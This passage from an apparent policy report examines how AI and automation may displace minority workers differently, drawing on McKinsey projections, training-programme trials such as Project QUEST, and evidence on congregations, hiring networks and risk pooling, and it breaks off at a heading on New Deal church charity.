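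Displacement is most likely when a task is standardised, easy to check and not very harmful if it goes wrong. McKinsey contrasts answering a routine billing question, which fits this description, with adjusting a patient's dose of medicine (Gioino, 2026, *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*). Tasks like the billing question make up a larger share of the hours that Black and Latino people work.

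The other large difference is physical work, which takes up 39% of Latino workers' working time, 35% of Black workers' and 26% of white workers'. A score for generative AI mostly leaves out this work, while McKinsey's forecast includes the robots that might do it. The table uses McKinsey's figures for physical work and displacement, and assumes for illustration that generative AI automates 60% of non-physical hours and robots automate 50% of physical hours.

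| Share of hours | Black workers | White workers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | 35% | 26% |
| Taken over by generative AI | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Taken over by robots | 17.5% | 13.0% |
| Taken over in total | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Displaced (40% and 37% of the total) | 22.6% | 21.2% |

White workers are clearly more exposed to generative AI than Black workers. The two groups are almost equally exposed when robots are included, and Black workers are more exposed when only displaced hours are counted.

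Robots need capital and infrastructure, so employers may adopt them more slowly than AI software. In that case, AI would affect office work, which white and Asian people are more likely to do, before physical work. Studies of the late 2020s and the 2030s could then reach opposite conclusions about which group AI had harmed most.

### Reading the 21% figure

McKinsey estimates that automation could reduce American work hours by 21% by 2035. That figure almost certainly already describes displaced hours, so multiplying it by the displacement shares for Black workers (40%) and white workers (37%) would apply the reduction twice.

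McKinsey's other estimates support that reading. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, reports that the firm expects AI to automate more than half of American work hours over the decade. If employers displace somewhat under 40% of those hours, the loss is about a fifth of all hours. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), the study that produced the 21%, estimates that automation could reduce demand for labour by the equivalent of 36 million jobs. It describes 11 million workers as about 7% of the workforce, so 36 million jobs are roughly 23%, which is close to the 21%, whereas a loss of 8% would be only about 13 million jobs.

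If automation took over 55% of every group's hours, it would displace about 22% of Black workers' hours and 20% of white workers' hours. The displaced share would be about 8% larger for Black workers than for white workers, whichever starting figure is right.

### Why career changes differ more than hours

McKinsey also projects that Black and Latino workers will be about 20% more likely than white workers to need an entirely new occupation by 2035. This gap can be larger than the 8% difference in displaced hours because people have to leave an occupation only if it shrinks overall, and many occupations that lose hours to automation will grow for other reasons.

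In a hypothetical example, automation removes 20% of the hours worked in growing occupations, but rising demand more than replaces them, so nobody has to leave. In shrinking occupations, automation removes 25% of the hours and demand restores only 5 percentage points, so a fifth of the workers must leave. If 10% of the majority and 12% of the minority work in shrinking occupations, and the rest work in growing ones, automation removes 20.5% of the majority's hours and 20.6% of the minority's. But 2.0% of the majority and 2.4% of the minority need a new occupation, so the minority's rate is 20% higher.

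Black workers are overrepresented in each of the six occupations that McKinsey projects will decline most steeply. They hold 37% of mail sorting and processing jobs, about three times their share of the workforce, and McKinsey expects demand for that work to fall by more than half. Among people who pack goods by hand, 43% are Latino, which is 2.3 times the Latino share of all workers.

The 20% is a relative difference, and the absolute difference is modest. If 7% of all workers need a new occupation, and workers in other groups have the same chance as white workers, about 6.6% of white workers and 7.9% of Black and Latino workers would need one.

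Ramírez and colleagues describe their results as model output rather than measurements, and give a range of 6 million to 16 million career changes, depending on how fast employers adopt automation. Their assumption about adoption is bold. McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* estimates that existing technology could, in theory, automate about 57% of American work hours. For more than half of all hours to be automated by 2035, employers would have to use nearly all of that potential, or the technology would have to keep improving. AI's recent progress makes further improvement likely, but employers may still be slow to reorganise work around it.

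McKinsey forecasts that total hours worked will still grow for every group, because it expects economic growth to create about 41 million jobs. Between 2025 and 2035, hours would rise by 1.4% for Latino workers, 2.1% for Black workers, 3.4% for white workers and 5.8% for Asian workers. On these numbers, AI would widen the gaps between groups.

These projections start from the jobs each group holds today, and earlier transitions give two reasons to be cautious about that starting point. First, groups can move into growing work at very different rates. Second, in places exposed to Chinese imports, much of the later job growth went to people who had been children or had never worked in the country when the imports arrived. Latino workers could therefore do much better than the projected 1.4% if many young Latino people enter nursing or the building trades.

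A forecast based on occupations also treats a Black and a white mail sorter as equally likely to lose their jobs, which was not true of the layoffs Wrigley-Field and Seltzer studied. If employers choose whom to dismiss in the same way when they adopt AI, the racial gap will be wider than McKinsey projects.

### Routes into growing work

McKinsey's estimates of "pathways" between occupations are a better guide to the harm from each job loss than the count of displaced hours. Ramírez and colleagues rate each possible move by four conditions: whether the new occupation is growing, how far the worker's skills carry over, whether the move would cut pay, and how long any legally required credential takes to get. A direct pathway needs little retraining and no pay cut. Only about one in seven of the workers who may have to change occupations has a direct pathway, and almost half face an "unpaved"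 one, blocked by missing skills, lower pay or credential requirements.

About 10% of affected workers who earn less than $38,000 a year have a direct pathway, compared with almost 40% of those in the top wage bracket. Lower-paid workers are also 7.6 times as likely as higher-paid workers to need a new occupation. Similarly, the exposed workers whom Manning and Aguirre rated as poorly equipped to adapt were mostly clerical staff.

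In *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Catlin, 2026), two McKinsey partners describe what moving between particular jobs would involve. An administrative assistant already does about 58% of what a project manager does, and would earn much more in that job. But many employers want a bachelor's degree and a professional certificate, which can take years and cost thousands of dollars. A packager has about 52% of the skills needed to make products in a factory, and that move requires no credential. A dishwasher has only about 20% of the skills of a home health aide, and 92% of healthcare support jobs pay wages in the bottom two-fifths.

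The packager's route is encouraging for Latino workers, who hold many packing jobs, but it leads into factories, where robots have lowered minority employment before. Black workers without degrees may find more of their routes closed. About 85% of growing jobs require a credential, 38% by law and 47% only because employers prefer one. Work Shift's *AI may narrow gateways to the middle class for Black workers* cites an earlier McKinsey report that found 74% of Black workers have no college degree.

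Catlin recommends that employers drop degree requirements that no law imposes and hire people for skills they can demonstrate. This would let more displaced clerks apply, but Black applicants' chances would also depend on how employers assess those skills. Among analytical jobs, Braun and colleagues found a clear disadvantage for Black men only where the work was less routine. An unstructured interview about "leadership potential" leaves more room for the assumptions that held Black applicants back than a practical test of scheduling or budgeting, which has results an employer can check.

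AI may lengthen job searches for minority workers even if it eliminates no more of their jobs than of majority workers' jobs. If it displaces tasks that are standardised and easy to check, the remaining jobs will involve more judgement, and employers find unfamiliar applicants hardest to assess for such jobs.

Measures of adaptability based on occupation leave this out, along with differences in savings between workers in the same occupation. Catlin points out that a worker with little money or a child to care for may sensibly refuse training that would pay off over ten years, because it begins with months without wages. If Black clerks have smaller savings than white clerks, they will be less able to adapt than their occupation's score implies.

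### The rural South

Location can also keep displaced workers out of growing jobs. About 76% of these jobs cannot be done remotely (Gioino, 2026, *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*). They include work in hospitals, on construction sites and in data centres. A displaced worker in a small town may have the right skills but live too far from the nearest employer who needs them.

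Many Black rural workers live in the American South, where companies are building many of their data centres. The Joint Center, a research organisation focused on Black Americans, argues in *Opportunities and Challenges of AI for Black Workers in the Rural South* (2026) that discussion of AI in "rural America" largely ignores these workers. It wants local governments to limit the harm from data centres and negotiate training and other benefits for residents.

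It reports that Black workers are over-represented in 17 of the 30 occupations most vulnerable to automation, in fields such as manufacturing, food service and security. That is only slightly more than the 15 or so that might occur by chance if a group's jobs were unrelated to automation risk. The size of the imbalance is more informative, and it is small. Black people are 13.7% of the workers in these fields and 12.3% of the general population. The comparison would be cleaner if both percentages were of the workforce.

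The Joint Center's figures on occupations also do not separate out the rural South, so they don't measure how much worse off Black workers there are than those in Atlanta or Chicago. Its information on local conditions came from interviews with training and education professionals, mainly in Alabama. These professionals know which courses exist and who enrols, but may hear less from workers who never seek help.

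McKinsey's figures give some reason to expect greater risk outside cities. Physical tasks take up 34% of rural workers' hours and 28% of urban workers' hours, and rural workers hold 28% of mail carrier and dishwasher jobs. But these figures cover rural people of every race. A Black worker in rural Alabama belongs to two groups that do more physical work than average, and adding the two differences would count some of the same work twice.

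### Early evidence on jobs

The clearest effect so far is on young people. According to Gioino, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in some highly exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. The title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*, which suggests that they did not find AI eliminating jobs across the economy.

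The 19% figure measures how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell behind their employment in less exposed jobs, not the share of them who lost their jobs. Suppose exposed and less exposed jobs each employ 100 young people at the start, and later employ 90 and 111. Employment in the exposed jobs is then 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. But total employment has risen by one, and some of the young people who would have held exposed jobs may be working elsewhere.

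A fall of this kind can happen without layoffs, if employers stop replacing junior workers who leave. The official American count of displaced workers would miss it, because people who were never hired have not lost a job. The long-term harm could still be large. Dwan-O'Reilly warns that many administrative and junior professional jobs lead to better careers, and that early unemployment can lower pay for years.

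The 19% figure is for young workers as a whole and isn't broken down by race or religion. Which group loses most depends partly on who would have got the jobs. If white and Asian graduates held most of the exposed junior posts, they would lose the most jobs in a hiring freeze. But employers with fewer vacancies can also be more selective, which may be one reason Couch and Fairlie found a larger unexplained gap between Black and white men's unemployment in recessions.

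A slowdown in hiring young people could affect an unusually large share of Muslims in England and Wales, who are young on average. In London, about 52% of workers aged 16 to 29 are in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 39% of those aged 50 or over. It is unclear how many Muslims would have entered these occupations.

### Separating AI from everything else

Employment figures by race since 2022 are much easier to find than evidence that AI changed them. In the official survey of workers displaced from 2023 to 2025, when many employers began using generative AI, a smaller share of Black workers than of white workers had found new jobs by early 2026. But the survey had no questions about technology, and several studies that predate generative AI also found that Black workers took longer to find jobs.

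The effect of generative AI on employment is also hard to isolate because of when the technology spread. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when central banks were raising interest rates and many technology firms had just finished a burst of pandemic hiring. TechEquity argues that companies have blamed AI for layoffs that really corrected this over-hiring. It has an interest in resisting the idea that AI makes job losses inevitable, but it may be right. Dwan-O'Reilly finds signs of slower recruitment for some administrative and professional jobs exposed to AI in the UK, but cannot separate them from the general cooling of the labour market.

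Comparisons between ethnic groups are also difficult because cuts in public employment or changes in immigration rules can affect one group much more than another. A better test would follow each group in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The final row of this invented example is a rough estimate of the effect linked to AI.

| Change in employment since 2022 | Black workers | White workers |
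|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | −6% | −5% |
| Less exposed occupations | −4% | −1% |
| Difference | −2 points | −4 points |

Comparing occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones suggests that AI hurt Black workers less than other workers. Looking only at the exposed occupations would suggest the opposite, because Black employment was falling for other reasons. The comparison still assumes that nothing else affected exposed occupations in particular, which would be wrong if, for example, a rise in interest rates hit banks and technology firms.

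American researchers could run this test by race, although small samples would make the results for Asian workers uncertain. They could not run it by religion because the official household survey does not record it. The census of England and Wales records religion, but the latest one took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Data on who uses AI would help show whether it assists or replaces people. In the UK, between 26% and 35% of workers or businesses report using it, almost double the share two years earlier. These national figures are not broken down by ethnicity or religion. Larger and more digitally advanced firms are more likely to use AI, so people who work for small family businesses may have less access to it.

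Differences in use would also need careful interpretation, because a group that uses AI heavily might be gaining from augmentation, or its employers might be preparing to manage with fewer people. Research cited by Dwan-O'Reilly finds that AI can help less experienced and lower-performing workers most, which could narrow pay gaps within an occupation. If minority workers are more often recent hires, they could gain more than their colleagues, provided employers give them the tools and keep them on.

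### Conditions that recur from earlier transitions

AI most resembles computerisation in its effect on office work. McKinsey expects automation to take over about 80% of hours in office and administrative support, and in London administrative staff make up almost 90% of workers at the highest level of exposure. Between 1980 and 2000, as white men left routine jobs, Black American men were entering clerical work, an occupation threatened first by computerisation and now by AI.

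AI can do analytical work, which computers mostly made more valuable. In the model by Hurst and colleagues, rising pay for abstract tasks widened the gap between Black and white men because white men did more of this work and earned more for it. If AI lowers pay for analytical work, the gap could narrow for the same reason, although both groups would become poorer. If AI instead makes good human judgement more valuable, the gap could widen again.

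Nobody yet knows which effect will be stronger. McKinsey expects AI mostly to assist people in management and law, which suggests the second will be. It also expects investment to concentrate in fields such as AI software, semiconductors and biotechnology, where a white worker is 30% to 50% more likely to have a job than a Black or Latino worker is. Even if AI narrowed the pay gap among office workers, the new wealth could go mainly to people who were already better off.

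The alternatives for Black workers who lose jobs to AI look worse than they were when Chinese imports closed factories after 2000. In that transition, growth in shops, warehouses and transport helped Black workers gain relative to white workers. Ramírez and colleagues now expect retail, transport and logistics to be among the main areas of decline, along with office work. They expect most growth to be in healthcare, construction and management, where many jobs require a licence or a degree and others pay little.

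Some evidence also suggests that Black workers have recently entered jobs that AI threatens. Work Shift reports that one in eight Black workers had moved within five years into what McKinsey calls gateway or target jobs, which offer better pay or prospects without requiring a four-year degree. These include entry-level coding and supervisory jobs in offices and factories. Axios' *Researchers warn AI could add billions to U.S. racial wealth gap* (2023) quotes McKinsey researchers warning that generative AI would change the routes Black workers take from low-wage to better-paid jobs.

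The one-in-eight statistic cannot show that Black workers are newer to these jobs without a matching figure for white workers. Recent entry into exposed jobs is clearer in some smaller communities, such as the ultra-Orthodox women who took up programming in the 2000s and the former mill workers' sons who became taxi drivers. For Black Americans, the best evidence would be how long Black and white workers had spent in each exposed occupation before 2022. Researchers could then tell whether AI is reaching people who have only just moved up, as automation did in the factories and telephone exchanges.

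## Whether community institutions cushion job loss

Community institutions can offer displaced workers new skills, money or introductions to employers. The evidence is strongest for training. A programme that church-based organisers founded in San Antonio, Texas, raised participants' earnings by about 15% eleven years after they joined the study. But it turned away people without a high-school qualification, and it recruited low-paid people who wanted better jobs, whether or not they had been laid off. Congregations and ethnic hiring networks can also help, but they are least able to do so when a whole trade collapses.

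### A training programme that began in the parishes

In 1990 Levi Strauss closed its San Antonio plant and laid off 1,100 low-skill workers. Communities Organized for Public Service (COPS) and Metro Alliance, two organising groups with strong links to the city's churches, had spent years campaigning for paved streets and proper drains, and now turned to jobs. *Escalating Gains* (Elliott and Roder, 2017) describes dozens of meetings at which the groups' leaders learned that local employers, especially in health care, had well-paid jobs they couldn't fill, and that some were recruiting overseas. The groups founded Project QUEST in 1992 to train local people for these jobs.

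QUEST sends people to study full time at community colleges and helps pay for tuition, books, transport and exam fees. Participants must attend weekly meetings on topics such as study skills, and counsellors help them find child care or deal with an unpaid bill. Staff then refer them to employers. In the trial, people received this support for 22 months on average.

Between 2006 and 2008, researchers offered places in QUEST to 207 people chosen at random from 410 applicants who wanted to train for health-care jobs. Nearly nine in ten applicants were women, and about three-quarters were Latino. All 410 had passed the same screening, so any lasting difference between the two groups should come from the offer of a place. The other 203 could still study on their own, and 77% of them attended college or training within six years, compared with 98% of the QUEST group. The trial therefore compares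 QUEST with the help people could find elsewhere, not with no training.

| Year after random assignment | QUEST group's average earnings | Control group's average earnings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,177 | $11,895 | −$1,718 |
| 2 | $13,557 | $14,660 | −$1,103 |
| 6 | $28,204 | $23,124 | +$5,080 |
| 9 | $34,934 | $29,208 | +$5,726 |
| 11 | $35,500 | $30,884 | +$4,616 |

The figures for the first six years come from surveys, and those for years 9 and 11 come from state wage records, in 2019 dollars (Arnold Ventures, *Evidence Summary for Project QUEST*, 2022). The gains in years 6 and 9 are statistically significant, but the gain in year 11 narrowly misses the usual threshold. Arnold Ventures' *Project QUEST* (2024) extends the record to 14 years. From year 9 onwards the QUEST group earned 15% to 20% more, or about $6,000 a year in 2022 dollars, but the gains in the last two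 years were no longer statistically significant. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic funder, helped pay for two of the follow-ups.

QUEST's gain lasted a decade, which is rare for a training programme. At first it came mainly from better jobs. In year 6, about 90% of the QUEST group and 87% of the control group worked at some point, but 43% of the QUEST group were in health-care occupations, compared with 31% of the control group. By year 11, the QUEST group was also more likely to have any work (84%, compared with 74% of the control group).

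QUEST's results for particular groups are less certain. The San Antonio Report, a local news outlet, reported that people who joined between the ages of 35 and 64 earned nearly $139,000 more over 14 years than similar people in the control group, compared with $54,000 more for participants as a whole. That would be encouraging for older factory workers, but only about a quarter of the people in the trial were in that age group. *Eleven Year Gains*, the U.S. Department of Labor's 2026 review of the trial, gives it a high rating for causal evidence but warns that the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the significant results probably arose by chance.

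Elliott and Roder put QUEST's cost at $10,501 per participant, with 41% going to staff and other direct services and only 22% to tuition. Later estimates, both in 2022 dollars, are $14,400 from Arnold Ventures and $16,244 in the San Antonio Report. The $54,000 gain is more than three times even the highest of these figures. In an earlier summary, Arnold Ventures also counted the cost of extra time in college and found that the gains exceeded the costs by $17,416 over the first 11 years.

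### The workers QUEST left out

When COPS and Metro Alliance designed QUEST, they required applicants to have finished high school and to have at least 20 working years ahead of them. They recruited mainly through parishes and churches, where organisers asked about family support and warned people how hard the course would be. "We were quite strict," one COPS leader recalled. By the time of the trial, the schooling rule still held, but the age rule had evidently loosened, because 6% to 10% of each group was 45 or older.

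That rule would exclude many of the workers whom earlier transitions hurt most, including many of the Black men who lost factory jobs to Japanese competition. A programme set up in response to a factory closure could therefore turn away some of that factory's workers.

The workers QUEST did accept also differed from someone who has just lost a good job. They had earned $11,387 on average in the previous year, and fewer than half had worked every month. For them, a nurse's pay was a large raise. A machinist who used to earn $40,000 could complete the same course and still be no better off than before the layoff. The trial doesn't measure how much of the cost of job loss QUEST would recover for a laid-off worker like that. Training also reduced participants' earnings by about $2,800 over the first two years, which is hard to bear for someone who has just lost their pay.

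The churches' contribution is hard to isolate because the researchers randomly assigned applicants to the whole programme, not to separate parts of it. The churches found applicants and their leaders pressed the city to pay, while colleges taught the courses and QUEST's staff counselled the participants. A secular charity with the same counsellors might have done equally well, or it might never have reached applicants who trusted their parish.

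### Other programmes that train for a chosen industry

QUEST is one of several "sectoral" programmes, which choose an industry with good vacancies and train people for it. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised trials of eight such providers, with about 6,500 participants. More than 75% of them were Black or Hispanic.

| Trial | People | Earnings gain at last follow-up | Cost per person |
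|---|---|---|---|
| Project QUEST | 410 | 15% in year 11 | about $10,500 |
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | 2,564 | 12% in year 6 | $4,459 to $7,527 |
| Year Up (young adults) | over 2,500 | 34% in year 5 | $23,135 |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three providers) | 1,014 | 29% in year 2 | not given |

The costs for WorkAdvance and Year Up are net of what similar services cost for the control group, so they aren't strictly comparable with QUEST's. QUEST's percentage also stops at year 11, where the review ends.

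Most of these providers are not community intermediaries. Besides QUEST, the clearest case is Jewish Vocational Service in Boston, one of the three providers in the Sectoral Employment Impact Study. It ran courses of about 20 weeks for clerical and medical-office jobs. All three providers raised participants' earnings by 27% to 35% in the second year. The trials are therefore good evidence for a method that community bodies can use, but they provide little evidence on whether community bodies use it better than other providers.

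In WorkAdvance, earnings rose by 13% over the second and third years, but the number of quarters in which people worked rose by only 5%, so most of the benefit must have come from better-paid work. The results depended heavily on the industry. Per Scholas, which trained New Yorkers for jobs in information technology, raised earnings by 31%. St. Nick's Alliance, also in New York, trained people for pest control and the removal of hazardous materials. More of them went into that work than would have otherwise, but their earnings didn't rise because it paid about the same as the jobs they would have found anyway.

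That result is a warning for programmes that respond to AI. A quarter of the people in the QUEST trial planned to become medical records coders, who turn clinicians' notes into standard codes. The work is rule-based and easy to check, so a course that was sensible in 2006 could now lead into another declining occupation. QUEST can change what it trains people for because it buys places on college courses, and it has since moved many students from nursing certificates to degrees as hospitals raised their requirements.

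Katz and colleagues suggest that these programmes also make up for participants' lack of contacts. Their staff know employers and can vouch for an applicant, as a foreman might for a cousin. A trusted recommendation and a recognised certificate could reduce statistical discrimination, because the employer would know more about the applicant. But an introduction may not be enough. Two WorkAdvance providers at first placed about half of their participants in jobs before any training. Staff thought the results were poor and largely gave up the approach. Participants who joined later did somewhat better, although the difference could be due to chance.

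All the programmes screened applicants. Depending on the provider, applicants needed reading and maths at a sixth- to tenth-grade level or a high-school qualification, and some had to pass a drug test. Applicants also had to attend interviews, which excluded less motivated people. The trials can't show how the same courses would affect the people who were screened out.

In three later trials, programmes offering six to eight months of health-care training produced no detectable earnings gains within three years. Katz and colleagues point out that participants received little more training than the control groups did, and that many of the jobs paid poorly.

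The Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement (VIDA), a sister organisation of QUEST in Texas's Rio Grande Valley, offers the most telling comparison. It spent almost $7,000 per participant on tuition and related expenses, according to Abt Global, and its participants earned significantly more college credentials. But Rolston and Walton (2022), in *Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement (VIDA)*, found no detectable effect on household income, financial resilience or well-being six years after random assignment. The trial had 958 applicants, more than twice as many as QUEST's. Household income includes the pay of spouses and other relatives, which can obscure a gain in one person's wages. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that QUEST's gains would appear elsewhere.

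Expansion has been difficult in San Antonio too. The city used QUEST as the model for Ready to Work, a much larger programme funded by a sales tax. By October 2024, 59% of graduates had found a full-time job paying at least $15 an hour within six months, against a target of 80%. After a year the share was 77%. QUEST, one of the four contractors, did about as well as the average. There is no control group, so these placement rates don't show whether Ready to Work raises earnings.

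Trainees may also take jobs that other people would have got. Katz and colleagues cite an experiment in France in which helping some people search for jobs left other job-seekers worse off where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Sectoral programmes try to avoid this by training people for jobs that employers struggle to fill, which is easier in a growing city than in a town where the main employer has just closed.

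### Congregations as insurance

A congregation can help a family through a bad year with cash, meals, a loan from another member or company. Dehejia, DeLeire and Luttmer (2007), in *Insuring Consumption and Happiness Through Religious Organizations*, tested whether Americans with religious ties cope better when their income falls. They used the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which records what households earn, spend and donate. In simplified form, the test is:

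change in spending = b × change in income + c × change in income × D

where D is 1 for a household that gives to a religious organisation and 0 for one that doesn't. If c is negative, the donors' spending depends less on their income. Suppose b is 0.4 and c is −0.1. When income falls by $10,000, a household that doesn't donate cuts its spending by $4,000 and a donor household cuts it by $3,000.

Dehejia and colleagues found that households that donated to religious organizations cut their spending less when their income fell. In a separate survey, people who attended religious services also lost less happiness when their income fell. The kind of protection may differ by race. In an earlier version of the study, the effect on spending was clearest among white households, and the effect on happiness was clearest among Black people. If that difference is real, Black churches may have done more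 to keep up their members' spirits than to replace their wages, perhaps because the other members had less money to give.

The study finds a difference between two kinds of household but doesn't establish its cause. People who donate may also have more savings, more dependable relatives or better credit, any of which would protect their spending without help from a church. The study also doesn't isolate job loss, because it counts a lost bonus as a fall in income too. The spending survey follows each household for only about a year, while the displaced white men in Quinby and Wettstein's study still earned at least 28% less than expected after ten years. A hardship fund that covers three months' rent would therefore look like good insurance in the survey, even though it would make little difference over a decade.

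Daniel Chen's *Club Goods and Group Identity* (2010) came closer to a natural experiment. During Indonesia's 1997–98 financial crisis, the price of rice rose much faster than many wages. Families who owned wet rice land could benefit, while government employees on fixed salaries could buy less. Families had acquired their land or government jobs before the crisis, so Chen could use these differences to separate the effect of hardship on religion from the effect of religion on hardship.

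Families that suffered more became more likely to join communal Koran study and to send children to Islamic schools. Hardship had a weaker effect on other kinds of group activity. Hardship also had less effect on Koran study where people could get credit, which suggests that families joined partly for material help and not only for comfort. Chen also found that religious participation was associated with easier access to credit and steadier consumption. The evidence is stronger that hardship drew people to Koran study than that Koran study relieved the hardship, because families chose whether to attend.

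*God Insures Those Who Pay?* (Auriol, Lassébie and colleagues, 2020) tested whether members of a Pentecostal church in Ghana donate partly to insure themselves. The experiment enrolled some members at random in a commercial funeral-insurance policy and gave others only information about it. All of them then divided money between themselves and various religious causes. Those with the policy gave significantly less to their own church. Because the policy was assigned at random, the difference must come from the insurance, which implies that members had donated partly to protect themselves.

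However, the insured members also gave less to other spiritual causes. Auriol and colleagues conclude that people expected some of their protection to come from God, although their survey suggests that material help from the congregation mattered too. The experiment therefore shows that people donate in the hope of insurance, but it doesn't measure how much a church pays out when a member loses a job. Funeral costs are also easier to share than the costs of layoffs, because deaths usually affect one family at a time.

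### Caste networks in Bombay

Working-class men in Bombay (now Mumbai) have long found jobs through their sub-caste, a hereditary community whose members usually marry one another. A man recommends a relative to his employer, who has reason to trust the recommendation because the man's reputation is at stake. *Traditional Institutions Meet the Modern World* (Munshi and Rosenzweig, 2006) studied how these networks affected children's prospects as the city's economy changed.

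Parents could choose a school that taught in Marathi, the local language, or one that taught in English. Marathi schools usually led to working-class jobs and English schools to white-collar ones. After India opened its economy in the 1990s, the pay advantage of white-collar jobs rose substantially. Munshi and Rosenzweig used a survey covering about 20 years of school enrolment and incomes to see which families responded.

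Sub-castes whose men did mainly working-class jobs kept sending boys to Marathi schools, but girls from the same sub-castes switched rapidly to English schools. Few women had held the jobs the networks controlled, so a girl gave up little by preparing for something else. This contrast makes the study persuasive, since poverty or a low opinion of schooling should have held back girls as well as boys. The evidence isn't conclusive, because parents may have had other reasons to plan differently for sons, such as expecting them to work alongside their fathers.

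A network can hold people back even when all of them would gain by leaving. Suppose every man in a network earns 100 in a factory, and an English-educated man could earn 120 in an office. If one boy leaves, he gains 20, but his relatives lose a contact whose recommendations were worth 30 to them in total, so they have reason to discourage him. If every boy left together, nobody would need the recommendations and each would be 20 better off, but families choose schools one child at a time.

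In the earlier formula for a group's loss, a hiring network can lower the cost of an ordinary job loss but raise the group's exposure to the next large shock. The girls face a risk too, because the office work that English schools opened to them is more exposed to generative AI than most factory work.

### When everyone loses at once

Mutual aid works by averaging. If each of n members has an uncertain loss and they share the total equally, each bears the average. Let σ² be the variance of one member's loss, and ρ the correlation between any two members' losses. The variance of the average is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

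variance of average loss = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the pool grows. The second approaches ρ, so adding members cannot remove the risk they share. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss (the square root of its variance) as a percentage of that of one person's loss.

| Correlation between members' losses | 100 members | 1,000 members |
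|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If 100 people pool their losses and those losses are uncorrelated, they remove nine-tenths of the uncertainty. If the losses have a correlation of 0.5, they remove less than a third, and adding another 900 members makes almost no difference. At that correlation, a pool of any size does no better than two people with unrelated risks.

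Suppose 100 members of a mutual aid fund each pay in $2,000 a year, and each has a 10% chance of a layoff that costs $20,000. In a typical year ten of them lose their jobs, and the fund's $200,000 covers their losses in full. But if they all work at one mill and it closes, their losses come to $2 million and the fund still has only $200,000. Each member gets $2,000, which is what he paid in that year. To cover those losses, the fund would need ten years of contributions with nothing paid out, or money from people outside the mill.

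A community that works in a single trade cannot insure itself against the collapse of that trade, as the Pakistani men in Oldham's mills found. Spreading across trades helps much more than adding members. Suppose again that the pool has 100 people, with a correlation of 0.5 between people in the same trade and none between people in different trades. If they all work in one trade, the pool's standard deviation is 71% of one person's. It falls to 50% if they divide equally between two trades, and to 23% if they divide equally among ten.

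This also limits what we can learn about technology from the studies of congregations. In an American spending survey, most households that lose income do so for their own reasons, such as illness or a single layoff, so their neighbours can afford to help. Indonesia's crisis hit the whole country, but it helped rice growers while it hurt salaried workers, so some villagers could support others. When a plant closes in a one-industry town, few people benefit and can help the rest.

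AI could make members of a community more likely to lose work at the same time, even if they work in different industries. A congregation might include a bookkeeper at a hospital, a claims clerk at an insurer and an administrator at a school. A recession in one industry would leave two of them with jobs, but software that does clerical work could threaten all three. Counting employers or industries would then understate the risk to the congregation's shared funds. A denomination that shares money between distant congregations would cope better with a local closure, but not necessarily with a change that affects the same tasks everywhere.

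Hiring networks have the same weakness. Suppose a displaced worker has ten friends with jobs, and each independently has a 10% chance of hearing about a suitable vacancy in a given month. The chance that at least one hears of a vacancy is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If five of the friends lose their jobs in the same closure and can no longer help, the chance falls to 41%. If all ten do, it falls to zero, and the friends start competing with the worker for the same vacancies. The most useful contacts in such a closure are members who left the trade years earlier, but a network like Bombay's gives people reasons to stay in the trade.

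## Whether community institutions take over the state's responsibility

When the US government cut welfare for non-citizens in 1996, churches replaced only an estimated 20 to 38 cents of each dollar it withdrew. It is harder to tell whether governments cut help because they expect churches, mosques and charities to step in, since most research measures how churches respond to governments rather than the reverse.

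A congregation can't insure its members against the collapse of a trade they all work in, so the money to support them has to come from a larger pool, usually taxpayers. People disagree about whether community institutions help that money reach people or give governments a reason not to spend it.

### The case for community bodies

Many supporters start from subsidiarity, a principle of Catholic social teaching that Pope Pius XI set out in 1931. It holds that a larger body, such as a state, should not take over what a smaller one, such as a parish, can do for itself. Parishioners may know that a laid-off machinist hasn't claimed benefits because he is too ashamed, a reason the staff at the benefits office don't know.

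People also trust those they know. The Institute for Faith, Work & Economics, a Christian advocacy group, cites a 1979 study by Don and Rachael Warren. They found that people in need were much more likely to turn to those who knew them best, including relatives and fellow churchgoers. Someone who can't complete an online benefit claim in English may also find a person at the mosque who can explain it in Bengali.

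The writer Marvin Olasky went further in 1992, arguing that the welfare state is inferior to the relief churches once gave because "only a richness of spirit can battle a poverty of soul". Gruber and Hungerman (2005), in *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression*, quote this argument but note that there is little quantitative evidence on the benefits of faith-based services. The Warrens' finding also shows only where people turn first, not how much help they get. A laid-off clerk may phone her cousin first, but the cousin may be unable to pay the clerk's rent.

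Subsidiarity does not justify cutting benefits, because it also obliges the larger body to help when the smaller one can't cope, for example when a mill closes and a whole congregation loses its wages.

### The shadow state

The best-known criticism is in the geographer Jennifer Wolch's book *The Shadow State* (1990), which describes how governments paid voluntary organisations to provide services that public agencies used to run. Voters had little control over these organisations, but the state kept a great deal through its contracts and rules. A church that runs a job centre on a city contract may hesitate to protest against the city's cuts. This does not always happen. The church-based groups that founded Project QUEST in San Antonio kept pressing the city to fund it.

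Another objection is that relying on community institutions can shift blame onto a community for problems that others helped cause. The sociologist Nikolas Rose uses the phrase "government through community" for policies that try to solve a problem within a community, often by changing how its members behave. Poor English did hold back Oldham's former mill workers, but managers had kept the men on night shifts, where they needed little English, and the government had paid mill owners to replace the old machines. English classes started by the local mosques might have been useful, but the people paying for them would have made none of those decisions.

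Both sides could be right about the same mosque. Its classes may be better than the local college's, and a minister may cite them to justify closing the college's course. The important question is then who has to act if the mosque runs out of money.

### Church charity during the New Deal

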